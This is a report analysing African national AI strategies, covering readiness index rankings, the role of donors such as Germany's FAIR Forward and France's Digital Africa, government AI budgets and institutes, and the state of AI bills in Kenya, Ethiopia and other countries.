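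Diallo and colleagues found one score too high, two too low and one about right. This supports their claim that the index is inaccurate, but it is weaker evidence that the index underrates African countries in general. The index's practice of counting missing data as zero is better evidence of that, because it can only lower a score.

Proposed new indicators include how fast a country takes up new technology and how rich it is. Measuring speed would give credit for Africa's rapid adoption of mobile banking. Adjusting for income is more questionable, because it might help a donor judge whether Rwanda's government does well for a poor country, but it wouldn't help a Rwandan hospital work out whether it can run AI software.

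The index has improved since 2022 and now covers all 54 African UN members, including Somalia and Equatorial Guinea, which the older edition left out. But some of the latest details still look wrong. Iida and colleagues write that Namibia is the only country in sub-Saharan Africa to have published AI ethics guidelines, although Rwanda's ministry describes its own guidelines as published and the OECD lists them. Tunisia scores 20 for policy capacity, the same as Namibia and Botswana, even though the OECD lists only Tunisia among the three as having adopted a strategy. The score apparently does not include that strategy.

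African researchers have begun to produce alternatives. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* reports that 97 researchers assessed all 54 African countries for the Africa AI Governance Index 2026. Local researchers are more likely to find a law or strategy published only on a ministry's website, which would reduce the amount of missing data.

### Does it cost anything to be late?

Publishing a strategy early seems to have brought little advantage by itself. Mauritius and Kenya published theirs about seven years apart and now rank 67th and 68th. Israel, whose strategy dates from 2025, ranks 16th. South Africa has no strategy but ranks highest in sub-Saharan Africa (Whitehead 2026, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*). Türkiye ranks 53rd, one place below Egypt, although its government has not kept commitments it made in a national strategy several years ago, according to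 Iida and colleagues.

These examples don't prove that strategies have no effect. Israel had a large technology industry long before it had a strategy, and nobody knows where Mauritius would be without one. But if the publication date mattered much, the ranking should show some sign of it.

Governments that wrote their strategies later could take newer kinds of AI into account. Kenya's ministry defines generative AI, large and small language models, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. It could therefore plan specific uses for language models, such as a chatbot that gives pregnancy advice in local languages. Mauritius's working group could not have done this in 2018. Mauritius and Egypt have each had to write a second strategy, and Japan has had to write a new one several times.

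This advantage does not last long. Kenya's list of defined terms does not include AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Five months after Kenya launched its strategy, China's State Council set targets for the use of agents. Kenya's strategy runs to 2030, but the ministry will probably have to revise it well before then.

Later governments could also copy policies that had worked, but few early governments had measured whether theirs did. Copying can also cause problems. Ethiopia's draft AI law borrows heavily from EU rules that the EU has partly postponed for lack of technical standards. Ethiopia has fewer specialists to write such standards, so its regulators would face the same difficulty with less help.

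Starting late matters more for some parts of a plan than for others. Chips go out of date within about five years, so a government that bought a supercomputer in 2018 would be replacing it by now, and a late buyer gets better hardware for the same money. Skills take much longer to build. A student who started university in 2017 could have finished a doctorate by about 2026, while one who started in 2025 will finish around 2034. Canada's first strategy went mainly into researchers and institutes, which are still useful after the government has changed its other priorities. Electricity supply and reliable public data also take many years to develop.

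Iida and colleagues similarly attribute the success of high-ranking governments to sustained work rather than single initiatives, and add that dedicated AI funding remains a gap in many countries. *Africa moves from AI ambition to action* (Gibson, 2026) reports a related conclusion that the Boston Consulting Group reached in 2026. The firm found that nearly all governments now set ambitions for AI, and that they differ mainly in how quickly they turn a strategy into coordinated action. It sells advice on putting strategies into action, so it has an interest in this finding, but its view fits the ranking better than the idea that early publication matters most.

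Egypt, Nigeria and Rwanda already match or beat Japan on policy, so better strategy documents would do little to close the gap. African governments can catch up fastest where they can buy or borrow what others have built, such as rented cloud computing and existing AI models. They cannot do the same with teachers, engineers and power stations, so starting eight years late could mean having them close to eight years late, unless they train and build faster than the early movers did.

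## What have FAIR Forward, Digital Africa and other foreign backers contributed?

Foreign donors helped several African governments write their AI strategies and paid for some of the data, training and start-ups that the strategies call for. Germany's FAIR Forward programme contributed the most to the strategies, helping with those of Rwanda, Ghana and Kenya. Digital Africa, a French programme, invests in start-ups and seems to have had no part in any government's strategy.

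The evidence suggests that donors have some influence on the ethics and data protection parts of the plans, and much less on the rest.

### FAIR Forward

Germany's development ministry, BMZ, funded FAIR Forward from 2019 to 2026, and the German development agency GIZ ran it. The programme worked with five African countries (Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda), as well as India and Indonesia. According to FAIR Forward's *Artificial intelligence for development cooperation*, it carried out Germany's AI strategy abroad. It worked to open up access to AI data and models, build local skills, and help governments write policy.

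The most visible results came from work on data. African-language text and speech were in short supply, so FAIR Forward paid local groups to collect more and publish it for anyone to use. In Rwanda, the start-up Digital Umuganda gathered recordings of spoken Kinyarwanda and used them to build speech recognition. It also helped to develop Mbaza, a chatbot that provided information about Covid-19 on basic mobile phones. More than 2.3 million Rwandans used it, according to GIZ's *Five FAIR Forward Products for replication & Replication Kit for AI Practitioners* (2026). Developers later reused some of this work for Tunga, a voice assistant for farmers.

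In the programme's impact report of May 2026, its staff members Dubey, Salvi and colleagues count 91 open datasets and 51 open AI models. Of 88 projects, 87 produced a dataset and 47 reached a pilot, but only 27 became working applications and nine found a business model that could sustain them.

FAIR Forward also shared the cost of data with other funders. It helped found the Lacuna Fund, in which eight governments, foundations and technology companies pooled more than $20 million for 89 grants. Reviewers later examined 47 of the fund's datasets and found evidence that 60% had been reused.

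To build AI skills, FAIR Forward published 53 online courses and ran bootcamps for women and minority groups in South Africa, Ghana, Rwanda and Uganda. Close to 8,000 people applied for 180 places. According to GIZ, a 20-week bootcamp costs about €65,000. This is cheap for an aid project, but at this scale the bootcamps could do little about a national shortage of specialists.

### Its part in the strategies

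FAIR Forward's policy work differed from country to country.

| Country | FAIR Forward's contribution to policy | What happened to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Experts and consultations for the AI policy; help in setting up the Responsible AI Office; a campaign to publicise the policy | Approved in April 2023 |
| Ghana | Support for the ministry in drafting a strategy; training for members of parliament and data protection officials; a guide for AI developers | New version launched in April 2026 |
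| Kenya | A guide for AI developers in 2023; consultations for the strategy | Launched in March 2025 |
| South Africa | Input to recommendations for a strategy; a tool for measuring the country's AI maturity | Draft policy withdrawn in April 2026 |
| Uganda | Training for policymakers | Strategy still under development |

In Uganda, FAIR Forward concentrated on applications, such as software that estimates coffee harvests from photographs. In South Africa, it launched its maturity assessment seven months after the government published the policy framework in August 2024, so the assessment could have informed only the draft policy that followed.

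The programme relied heavily on consultants. In 2021 it hired the research group Data-Pop Alliance for reports, guidelines and advice on AI and data policy, as described in the group's *Consulting Services on International AI Policy and Data Governance Policies*. According to FAIR Forward's *Lessons Learned*, GIZ also hired a firm in "a large African country" to run the consultations and draft the national strategy with the responsible ministry. The country is probably Kenya, the largest of the three whose strategies the programme supported.

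GIZ staff describe their role there as neutral facilitation. That is a little generous, because an agency that hires the drafter has already made an important choice. The staff also openly told the ministry about GIZ's values on responsible AI.

In 2021 FAIR Forward worked with South Africa and the Smart Africa Alliance on the alliance's AI blueprint. It also set up the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network, where officials from partner countries compared problems. BMZ Digital.Global's *Local answers to global AI challenges* describes how the network and FAIR Forward wrote an *AI Policy Playbook* for other governments.

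GIZ had planned for the network to last two years, but the most useful exchanges came after three to five years. Officials from India and Indonesia, for example, arranged an exchange only in the fifth year.

### What the programme's numbers count

The 2026 impact report contains some very large figures. Dubey and colleagues compiled them from the programme's own information and acknowledge in a disclaimer that the figures were not independently verified.

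| Figure | What it seems to count |
|---|---|
| More than 1 billion people able to take part in digital life in their own language | Speakers of the languages in the datasets |
| 256,400 professionals trained | Mostly learners on atingi, GIZ's online learning platform |
| 165 million people with better AI governance | The whole populations of Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa |
| 34 countries with AI frameworks, through Smart Africa | Members of the alliance, which the report elsewhere puts at 42 |

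The billion speakers are potential users, so a Swahili speaker is counted with or without a phone. GIZ's website gives a figure of 600 million, also for people who could use AI services as a result of its work.

The training figure is less impressive than it looks, since 254,127 of the 256,400 people were online learners. The programme's target was for 16,000 people to complete a course successfully. Dubey and colleagues write only that the learners "have benefited" from the courses, a description that could include people who left after one lesson.

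The governance figure is the weakest. The four countries together have roughly 165 million inhabitants, so the programme appears to have counted everybody. Dubey and colleagues write that these people "would see a benefit" from better frameworks, but FAIR Forward claims on its website that they already have. More than a third of them live in South Africa, which has no AI policy in force. The impact report describes the South African draft as about to go to Parliament and into the Government Gazette, but the department had already published it in the Gazette and the minister had withdrawn it.

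The report is also inconsistent about how many national policies the programme supported. The introduction's list of key achievements and the policy chapter both give three national AI strategies (Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda). A diagram of the programme's approach shows five national strategies and frameworks, plus one for Africa as a whole. A summary of results names six countries, adding South Africa, India and Indonesia.

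The best count of strategies is three. Six makes sense as a total if it includes guidelines and other partial work, such as a handbook on data protection for Indian developers. The figure of five is harder to explain, but Dubey and colleagues may have counted the Smart Africa blueprint as the sixth framework in one place and as a sixth country in another.

One of the programme's tests of success was also rather easy to pass. FAIR Forward aimed to have 52 of 70 decision-makers confirm that a policy took account of data protection, ethical standards, open public resources or practical relevance. Practical relevance alone was enough for an official to agree.

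### Lessons from the policy work

The staff's published lessons are more useful than these totals because they include things that went badly. Their main conclusion is that carrying out a policy matters more than writing it. Several countries took three to four years to write, discuss and adopt a strategy before they could start carrying it out.

In one example from GIZ, a country it does not name had a first draft of its strategy ready in October 2022 and released the strategy in January 2025, 27 months later. In its 2025 playbook, GIZ advises governments to allow 27 months for the whole process, including the first draft. That advice is optimistic by the programme's own experience, since the stages after the first draft alone took that long in that case.

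FAIR Forward staff found that adoption of a strategy depended mostly on outside events rather than on its text. In one country, an election brought in people who were keener to carry out the plan. The staff recommend starting implementation during drafting. One government costed every action early, which forced ministries to discuss budgets before they had agreed to the plan. In another country, the data protection office trained its staff while officials were still writing the policy.

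Consultation worked less well than the programme had hoped. During the drafting of one major strategy, companies participated heavily through organised, funded lobbying. Civil society groups participated much less because they had fewer technical experts and no funding for the work, and because the organisers did too little to reach them. According to the staff, this gave industry disproportionate influence on the policy. They recommend paying civil society groups to participate, since an open invitation is not enough.

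The staff also learned to ask why a government wanted a strategy. Some governments wanted to lay long-term foundations, while others mainly wanted to show that they understood new technology. The difference matters to donors because the second group may lose interest once the strategy is launched.

### What replaces it

FAIR Forward has ended without an obvious successor for its policy work. GIZ still offers governments advice on AI strategies through its general digital services and the AI Hub in Rwanda. It also refers them to two outside partners, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data and The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI governance. GIZ labels the policy service a "beta" product because the field changes quickly, few groups can give this advice, and there are no agreed standards for writing an AI policy.

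The programme also left a "replication kit" of guides, courses, datasets and lessons that anyone may reuse. The guides can help officials plan a consultation, but officials would still need funding to hold one.

The language work has better prospects. In April 2025 Masakhane, a network of more than 2,000 African researchers, launched the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which funds new datasets and applications. FAIR Forward helped design the hub, and several other donors support it, so it does not depend on one German budget.

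The timing is unfortunate for Ghana, whose government launched its new strategy in April 2026, a month before FAIR Forward published its closing report. If the programme's staff are right that the hard part starts after adoption, Ghana will have less German help for that part than it had while drafting. The Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, which FAIR Forward helped set up, has taken on some of the coordination between the government, universities and donors.

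### Digital Africa

Digital Africa began in 2018 as an association, following President Emmanuel Macron's call for a new kind of partnership between France and Africa. From 2020 it ran a series of support programmes for entrepreneurs. It is now a subsidiary of Proparco, the part of the French development agency AFD that finances private companies. In 2024 it became an investor in very young start-ups, and it also offers them some training and business support.

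When Proparco and Digital Africa moved closer together, Proparco announced that the two would commit €130 million to African digital start-ups between 2022 and 2025, twice the sum Macron had announced in 2018. Only a small part of this can have gone through Fuzé, Digital Africa's main instrument.

Fuzé invests at the "pre-seed" stage, when a company may have little more than its founders and an early product. It invests €20,000 to €100,000 at a time, according to Launch Base Africa's *Europe’s Investors Rally Behind New Push to Fund Africa’s AI Startups*. By May 2026 it had backed more than 70 start-ups in 16 countries, according to Launch Base Africa's *France’s Digital Africa Launches $58M Seed Fund*. Even at the maximum of €100,000 each, 70 investments would total €7 million.

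Digital Africa claims that every euro it invests attracts more than four from others. This is plausible, since the telecoms group Orange matches some of Fuzé's investments, but the figure does not show how much of that money would have come anyway.

#### The seed fund

Digital Africa announced a larger fund, the DA Seed Fund, at the Africa Forward summit in Nairobi on 12 May 2026. The fund is meant for companies that have used up their first money but are still too small for bigger investors, according to *From spark to scale*, Digital Africa's own announcement (Beuque, 2026). It will invest €300,000 to €2 million each in about 30 companies across some 20 countries, especially those that private investors neglect. Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Egypt receive more than 80% of African venture capital.

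Digital Africa's seed fund is aiming for €30 million and can accept no more than €50 million, according to Africa Private Equity News' *Digital Africa launches €30m seed fund*. News reports gave its size as anything from €30 million to $58 million, which is the upper limit in dollars. The average first investment is €300,000, so first investments in 30 companies would use about €9 million. Most of the rest would presumably go to later rounds in the companies that do well.

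Some of the money was not yet in place at the launch. The European Commission, the West African Development Bank and Proparco had confirmed their interest but had not disclosed how much they would contribute.

#### The AI competition

AI is one of the fund's six priority fields, along with financial technology, health, climate, space and digital infrastructure. In spring 2026, Digital Africa also ran the AI Fuzé Challenge, a competition for AI start-ups, with partners including Proparco and the investment firms Partech and AfricInvest. Founders could apply until 29 April, and those selected would present their companies to investors at the Nairobi summit. Digital Africa promised to invest in at least one of those companies.

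Fuzé had already backed several AI companies, including the Tunisian road-safety start-up GENOW, the Algerian farming start-up Amaya Ag and two Moroccan firms, Hypeo AI and ToumAI.

#### Is there a link to any government's strategy?

There is no evidence that Digital Africa has advised a government on its AI strategy or paid for one. Its own account of its history covers start-ups, training and investment, and does not mention national AI policy.

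The fund's choice of countries supports this. Its recent investments were in Tunisia, Ghana, Cameroon, Tanzania, Côte d'Ivoire, Uganda and Morocco, and only three of the seven are on the OECD's list of countries with an adopted strategy. Two of its four AI companies named above are in Morocco, which has no adopted strategy. Digital Africa evidently looks for companies and neglected markets, and does not require a country to have a national strategy.

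The programme could still help governments meet their targets, because early investors are scarce in most African countries. Egypt's government, for example, wants more than 250 AI start-ups by 2030. But if an AI company in Tunis or Accra succeeds with French money, it will be hard to attribute that success to the national strategy.

Another part of the AFD group plans support that is closer to the needs set out in the strategies. Around the time of the Nairobi summit, AFD announced a partnership with IRD, a French public research institute, to develop a high-performance computing network for research. Computing power is among the needs that African strategies most often lack money for.

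### Other donors

Canada and Britain jointly fund AI research and policy work in Africa, mainly through AI for Development, a programme of Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). In Ghana, IDRC led the creation of the Responsible AI Lab, in partnership with Germany's FAIR Forward programme. FAIR Forward also supported the drafting of Ghana's AI strategy, and the FCDO later helped review it and get it adopted.

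UNESCO offers governments a readiness assessment, in which experts examine a country's laws, institutions, economy, education and technical infrastructure and recommend next steps. The assessment follows UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its member states adopted by consensus. UNESCO therefore has a better claim than any single donor to be applying standards that African governments accepted. UNDP does similar studies, such as its review of Rwanda's AI potential.

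The Gates Foundation pays mostly for applications. Besides the AI Scaling Hub in Rwanda, it funded a farm advice platform that FAIR Forward coordinated. Farmers can ask it questions in their own language by phone, app or messaging service. More than 40,000 farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar have used it since 2024, according to Dubey and colleagues. They say that one government adviser may have to serve 5,000 farmers in some regions, and that a visit can cost up to $35.

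Japan has concentrated on training. At a summit with African leaders in Yokohama in August 2025, then prime minister Shigeru Ishiba promised to train 30,000 AI specialists in Africa over three years. Japan's aid agency, JICA, normally carries out this kind of training. The pledge covers the whole continent but is about the same size as Egypt's national target for AI experts.

France and Britain also co-funded the OECD's workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. The resulting case study has the fullest recent list of African strategies, so the record of which countries have a strategy depends partly on foreign funding.

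Foreign funding is shrinking. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and Britain is cutting its aid budget from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. Dubey and colleagues cite "receding public funding" as an argument for open data and models that several countries can share.

The cuts probably matter less for strategy documents, which cost little, than for the work that follows. They also make private foundations more important. A foundation can act faster than a ministry, as the Rwandan hub showed, but it answers to trustees whom voters in Germany or Rwanda cannot remove.

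### Do donors shape the content?

The best evidence for the charge is FAIR Forward's own results table, which includes a target for policy frameworks in three partner countries. The frameworks had to come from a process with many participants and be "built on European and international premises", such as transparency, traceable decisions and data protection. German officials had thus chosen some of the principles before the consultations began.

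The target, though, only required the programme to introduce the framework into the national policy debate, and a government did not have to adopt it. The principles were also hardly foreign by then. Ghana had passed a data protection law in 2012 and Kenya in 2019, and African governments had accepted transparency as a principle when they adopted UNESCO's recommendation. Many African data protection laws follow European models, however, so some European influence had arrived earlier through those laws.

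#### Who wrote the plans

Supporters of these programmes point out that the ministries in Rwanda, Kenya and Ghana consulted people in their own countries, led the work and put their names to the results.

This shows that local people had a say, but not how much. A drafter decides which comments to use, and in at least one country GIZ had hired the drafter. The programme's own staff warn that visible foreign influence can damage a policy's legitimacy and the donor's reputation, and recommend staying in the background. That is sensible if the aim is to leave decisions to the government, but it also makes a donor's influence harder for outsiders to see.

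Governments can also use donors for their own purposes. According to GIZ staff, one West African government asked the agency for help partly to signal that it agreed with responsible AI principles. The government presumably valued its association with the German agency as well as the advice.

#### What the texts show

Ghana is the clearest case of a government setting its own policy rather than simply copying its donor's. FAIR Forward's central idea was open data that anyone can use, but Ghana's new strategy would reserve most of its national dataset for Ghanaians. The strategy also includes the AGI laboratory, which is unlikely to have come from a German adviser.

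Iluobe and Selvan's safety ratings of 13 countries' plans point the other way. All four of FAIR Forward's partners in the sample (Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa) scored medium or medium-high, while six of the other nine countries scored low. Four countries picked at random from the 13 would include no low scorers only about one time in 20.

German advice may therefore have strengthened the ethics sections, but Nigeria and Ethiopia scored at least as high without being partners. Language could also explain the difference. The four partners all use English as an official language, while five of the six low scorers use mainly French or Arabic, and the ratings may be less reliable for those languages. Germany may also have chosen governments that already cared about ethics.

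Copying was more common where the programme was absent. Ethiopia, whose drafters took much of their AI bill from the EU's AI Act, was not a partner country. Neither was any country in North Africa, where Ogoh, Eke and Stahl found that AI policies increasingly resembled those of Europe and North America. Other European donors may have been active in these places, but officials can copy without a donor's help. The EU's law is public, detailed and complete, and the African Union refers its members to it, so it is a natural starting point for a small team with a deadline.

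Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a government's text before and after foreign advice, which would settle what the backers contributed. Ghana would be a good place to start, because it has an older strategy from the years of German support and a much-changed new one. A researcher could check which passages survived and whether they match the language of GIZ's other publications.

#### What donors pay for

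Donors probably have more influence through the projects they choose than through the wording of strategies. FAIR Forward's results table has targets for datasets, courses, events and policy papers, but none for computing capacity. The Gates Foundation pays for tools in health, farming and education. These choices are reasonable, since datasets and courses are affordable and a data centre may cost more than a whole aid programme.

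Foreign backers leave the most expensive parts of the plans to the governments. Digital infrastructure makes up half of the estimated cost of Kenya's strategy. In 2026, after six years of German support, Rwanda's minister still listed insufficient computing infrastructure among the country's problems.

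## Have the African plans led to spending, institutions and laws?

African governments with AI plans have set up institutes and councils, trained some specialists and released a few language models. They have been slower to fund the plans and slower still to pass laws. By October 2025 only a handful had included money for AI in a national budget, and a Kenyan Senate committee has since advised against proceeding with an AI bill.

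### Scores for 24 countries

Onunwa and Shehu, whose October 2025 review ranked Egypt and Ethiopia first, asked how far governments had moved from writing strategies to carrying them out. They judged each country on 12 criteria and gave it a total out of 24, which works out at two points per criterion. The criteria fall into four groups:

- policy design: a finished strategy, specific plans and a responsible institution
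- implementation: a budget, broad participation and projects under way
- governance: laws, ethics and monitoring
- external engagement: regional cooperation, international cooperation and foreign investment in AI

| Score | Countries |
|---|---|
| 20 | Egypt, Ethiopia |
| 19 | Kenya, Mauritius, South Africa |
| 18 | Nigeria, Senegal, Zambia |
| 17 | Ghana |
| 16 | Algeria, Lesotho, Rwanda |
| 13–15 | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritania, Tanzania |
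| 10–12 | Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Namibia |
| 3–9 | Botswana, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gabon, Republic of Congo, Zimbabwe |

More than half of these countries had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had a budget, a law or a monitoring system for it. Most governments relied on donors or on general technology budgets, which ministries can easily divert. Some strategies were not public. Cameroon's government launched one in July 2025 but had not released the text three months later. The OECD's list of adopters omits Cameroon, so it may undercount Central Africa's strategies by one.

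The review is a desk study by Column, a British company that produces research reports and content for business clients. Shehu runs the company and has a doctorate in informatics, and Onunwa is a data scientist. Many of their sources are government pages and news stories, but some are posts on Facebook, LinkedIn, Instagram and X. Three of the links carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses it suggests, which is a reason to check the sources but does not make them wrong.

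Onunwa and Shehu get some details wrong. They say they cover 20 countries but score 24. They give Tanzania 10 points in one paragraph and 13 at the end of the same page. They describe Egypt's second strategy using the four pillars of the first, and date South Africa's policy framework to October 2024 instead of August. They say Kenya's government has a $1.1 billion budget, but call the same sum an estimate in their recommendations.

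The scoring also gives a quarter of its points for external engagement, so a country can raise its score by hosting summits and attracting data centres without making any progress on its national plan. This may be why South Africa, which had no adopted policy, scored three points more than Rwanda. Small differences in score therefore mean little. The broader finding about budgets, laws and monitoring is more reliable, partly because officials describe the same problems.

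### What officials say is holding them back

According to the OECD, officials from 12 countries who met in Nairobi in March 2026 named lack of money, unclear mandates and weak coordination between ministries among their main obstacles. Monitoring systems were still "emerging in most countries". This fits the 2025 review.

But the officials also described problems that Onunwa and Shehu's criteria don't cover, such as scarce computing power, unreliable data and the emigration of specialists. A government could therefore get full marks even if few offices in the country have steady electricity. The officials also worried about what happens after a trial ends, because AI systems need monitoring, maintenance and retraining, and the money for these often runs out. Onunwa and Shehu count trials as evidence of implementation, so they may credit projects that will not last.

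Officials have an interest in blaming infrastructure and budgets rather than their own ministries, but published figures support at least what they say about budgets.

### What governments have budgeted

Onunwa and Shehu identify four sums that governments had set aside mainly for AI or closely related work. The dollar figures for Mauritius and South Africa are approximate conversions.

| Country | Sum | In dollars | Purpose |
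|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 1.13 billion birr for 2025/26 | 7.7 million | Ethiopian AI Institute |
| South Africa | 98.5 million rand for 2025/26 | 5.5 million | Research in AI and other digital technologies |
| Mauritius | 25 million rupees for 2025/26 | 550,000 | AI in the public sector |
| Zambia | 8 million kwacha | 335,000 | Rules, training and awareness |

Together these allocations come to about $14 million, less than the $17 million promised to Rwanda's AI Scaling Hub, although the hub's money covers several years. Governments do not always spend what they allocate.

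The Ethiopian Institute's budget was 42% higher than the year before, but the birr has lost more than half its value against the dollar since the government floated it in July 2024. The larger budget is therefore worth over a quarter less in dollars than the previous one was before the float, so the Institute can buy fewer foreign chips and less foreign software.

Other governments have estimated the cost of their plans without clearly funding them. Senegal's would cost 26 billion CFA francs (about $46 million) from 2024 to 2028. Benin's would cost about $8.3 million over five years, and officials hoped to raise the money from the state, companies and donors. More than halfway through that period, most of Benin's 123 planned actions had not started.

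#### Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt and Ghana

Kenya's plan has the largest estimated cost in Africa, at 152 billion shillings, but foreign organisations helped fund much of the early work. Google's charitable arm was paying to train 3,000 young people, and Britain was co-funding an AI challenge fund. The largest promise was a $1 billion package from Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, which included a data centre running on geothermal power. It was made in May 2024, ten months before the strategy, so the strategy can't have caused it.

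Nigeria's 2024 draft AI strategy had no budget lines. Two UN agencies, Meta, Google and Microsoft provided $3.5 million to start the work, or about one and a half US cents per Nigerian. Much larger sums were going into data centres, including $240 million for one centre, but these are commercial projects that would probably have gone ahead without the strategy.

Egypt's second strategy suggests sources of finance but does not commit money to particular items. The evidence of progress is clearer for training than for infrastructure. In July 2025 the government celebrated the graduation of 1,300 AI trainees, about 4% of the 30,000 experts it wants by 2030. Africa50, an infrastructure investor that African governments helped set up, put $15 million into an Egyptian data centre. Onunwa and Shehu also list a €1.8 billion data centre in the new administrative capital, but they cite only a project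 page for it.

Progress on Egypt's plan can be checked because it has indicators with targets after one, three and five years. The first results should have been due around January 2026.

Ghana's first strategy had a timetable but no financing plan, and Onunwa and Shehu wrote before its far more ambitious replacement came out. The best-known public training scheme is the One Million Coders Programme, which the OECD lists among Ghana's initiatives. Its target is close to the new strategy's goal of training a million young people in AI, so the government may count some people toward both, although coding and AI skills only partly overlap.

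### Karnak and Atlas

Language models are among the clearest products of the national plans. Egyptian officials call Karnak, the government's Arabic model, "sovereign digital infrastructure". They also intended it to be open-weight, so that local companies could download it and build on it.

Nigeria's government launched its model, Atlas, in September 2025 with the Nigerian company Awarri. Atlas is also open, and its languages include Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Officials expect most of the benefit to come from applications built on it. This is sensible because few people outside software companies will use the model directly.

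It is too early to call either model a success. Neither the OECD nor Onunwa and Shehu report how many users the models have or compare their accuracy with that of commercial models. The comparison matters because foreign models also keep improving in African languages. If a ministry finds that a commercial model handles Hausa better than Atlas does, Atlas will still be useful as a source of open data and as training for Nigerian engineers, but harder to justify as a product.

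Other governments have also become involved in developing AI models. Algerian researchers have built a model for the country's spoken Arabic and for Tamazight, the Berber language. Benin, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire worked together on a voice model for Fon, which is spoken mainly in Benin. Cameroon's government plans a "GPT Cameroon".

This kind of work doesn't require a national strategy. The Masakhane researchers began in 2018, before nearly every African strategy, and have since built open tests covering more than 100 African languages. They work across borders, which suits languages spoken in more than one country. The main advantage of a government model such as Karnak is that the government can order ministries to use it, which Masakhane cannot do with its tools.

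### Ethiopia's institute and Nigeria's centre

A 2022 regulation gives the Ethiopian AI Institute an unusually wide mandate. The institute leads AI research, develops and sells AI products, drafts national policies and laws, helps the police with crimes involving AI, and regulates private companies' research and development, according to Yilma and Wodajo. It reports directly to the prime minister. Its products include a system for detecting breast cancer, language tools, and software for finance and agriculture.

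The Institute has a conflict of interest. If a start-up in Addis Ababa built a rival cancer detector, the Institute would compete with it for hospital contracts while regulating its research. The Institute could learn about the product early or impose conditions that its own product does not have to meet. The draft AI bill, which Institute staff wrote, would worsen the problem by giving the Institute more regulatory powers. Investors would have reason to worry even if the Institute's managers behaved properly.

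A practical argument for the arrangement is that Ethiopia has few AI specialists, so a separate regulator might have to hire from the Institute or operate without people who understand the technology. A single body also has only one budget to defend, which may help explain why Ethiopia has one of the few dedicated AI budgets in Africa.

However, the government could keep the specialists together and still move the power to approve or punish companies to another body, such as the data protection authority or the medicines regulator. The African Union recommends an independent enforcement body, and an institute that sells products and answers to the prime minister does not fit that description.

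Nigeria's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics has a narrower role. Yilma and Wodajo cite it as an example of the AI institutes that African governments have created, most of which concentrate on research. It belongs to NITDA, the state technology agency, and shares oversight of the strategy with the communications ministry. It also hosts a 100-million-naira AI fund from Google, worth roughly $65,000. Companies have less to fear from the centre than from Ethiopia's Institute, but it also has less power to impose its decisions.

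Cameroon's government has chosen a presidential council, a new AI authority and a private company, ST Digital, which would help manage the AI plan from its data centre in Douala. The company's involvement could bring in equipment that the state can't afford, but Onunwa and Shehu point out that it also raises questions about who controls the data.

### The AI bills

#### Kenya

Kenya has the best-documented attempt to pass an AI law. In February 2026, iAfrica reported, the High Court issued an order on an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened rights such as privacy and equality. Later that month Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (Parliament of Kenya, 2026), which had its first reading on 2 April.

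The bill would create three bodies. An AI commissioner would register systems, carry out audits and investigate complaints. An AI authority would set standards and run "sandboxes", where start-ups can test products under supervision. An advisory committee would monitor new risks. Fines would go up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or a share of annual turnover. Some offences, including harmful deepfakes, could bring up to two years in prison.

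Kenya's AI bill sorts systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. According to CIO Africa's *Kenya tables AI bill proposing regulator risk rules and penalties*, this approach also matches the national strategy. *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) describes the government's approach in July as a dedicated bill combined with a tighter cybercrime law.

The technology committee of Kenya's Senate rejected the AI bill in October. Its members thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. Ngugi finds the concern reasonable, because most Kenyan AI companies are small firms that adapt open-source tools and have no lawyers on staff, but he adds that rejecting the bill leaves the original problem unsolved.

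On 4 December Whitehead reported the committee's recommendation that the Senate should not proceed until there is a national AI policy. The country had launched a national AI strategy 20 months earlier, but the committee evidently does not think the strategy settles what a law should contain.

The Senate committee's recommendation against Kenya's AI bill is not final. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page from a Kenyan group that tracks parliament, lists the bill at the second reading stage with no recorded vote. If the Senate follows the recommendation, though, Kenya is unlikely to have an AI law soon.

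#### Ethiopia, Morocco and others

The Ethiopian AI Institute was still finalising its bill in 2025. In September 2026 the Council of Ministers approved measures on data governance, electricity, tax, defence and the powers of federal bodies, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026). That summary does not mention AI, so the bill's status is unclear. The measure on federal bodies might change whom the Institute answers to.

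Morocco's proposed law would create a regulatory agency. Parliament had not passed it when Yilma and Wodajo wrote in 2025.

Egypt and Nigeria had no general AI law in October 2025. Egypt's government had promised a regulatory framework and opened a centre for responsible AI. Nigeria's strategy proposed an ethics expert group without enforcement powers. Zambia's parliament had debated AI rules, and Cameroon's government had announced proposals for a law but had not sent them to parliament.

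### Have strategies failed to become law?

Yilma and Wodajo argue that African countries have not moved from strategy to legislation. They name Morocco and Ethiopia as the only two where anyone had proposed a law or publicly announced plans for one.

Onunwa and Shehu found no general AI law in any of the 24 countries they studied in October 2025, and Kenya's attempt to pass one has since run into trouble. Mauritius is a small exception. In 2021 it adopted binding rules for financial advice from robots and AI systems, though these cover only investment services. The rules may have grown out of its 2018 strategy, which made financial technology a priority.

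The second part of their claim is out of date, and it was probably too strong when they made it. By October 2025, Cameroon's government had announced its proposals and Kenya had a draft bill. Kenya's bill shows that a strategy can lead to a legislative proposal, even if the proposal fails.

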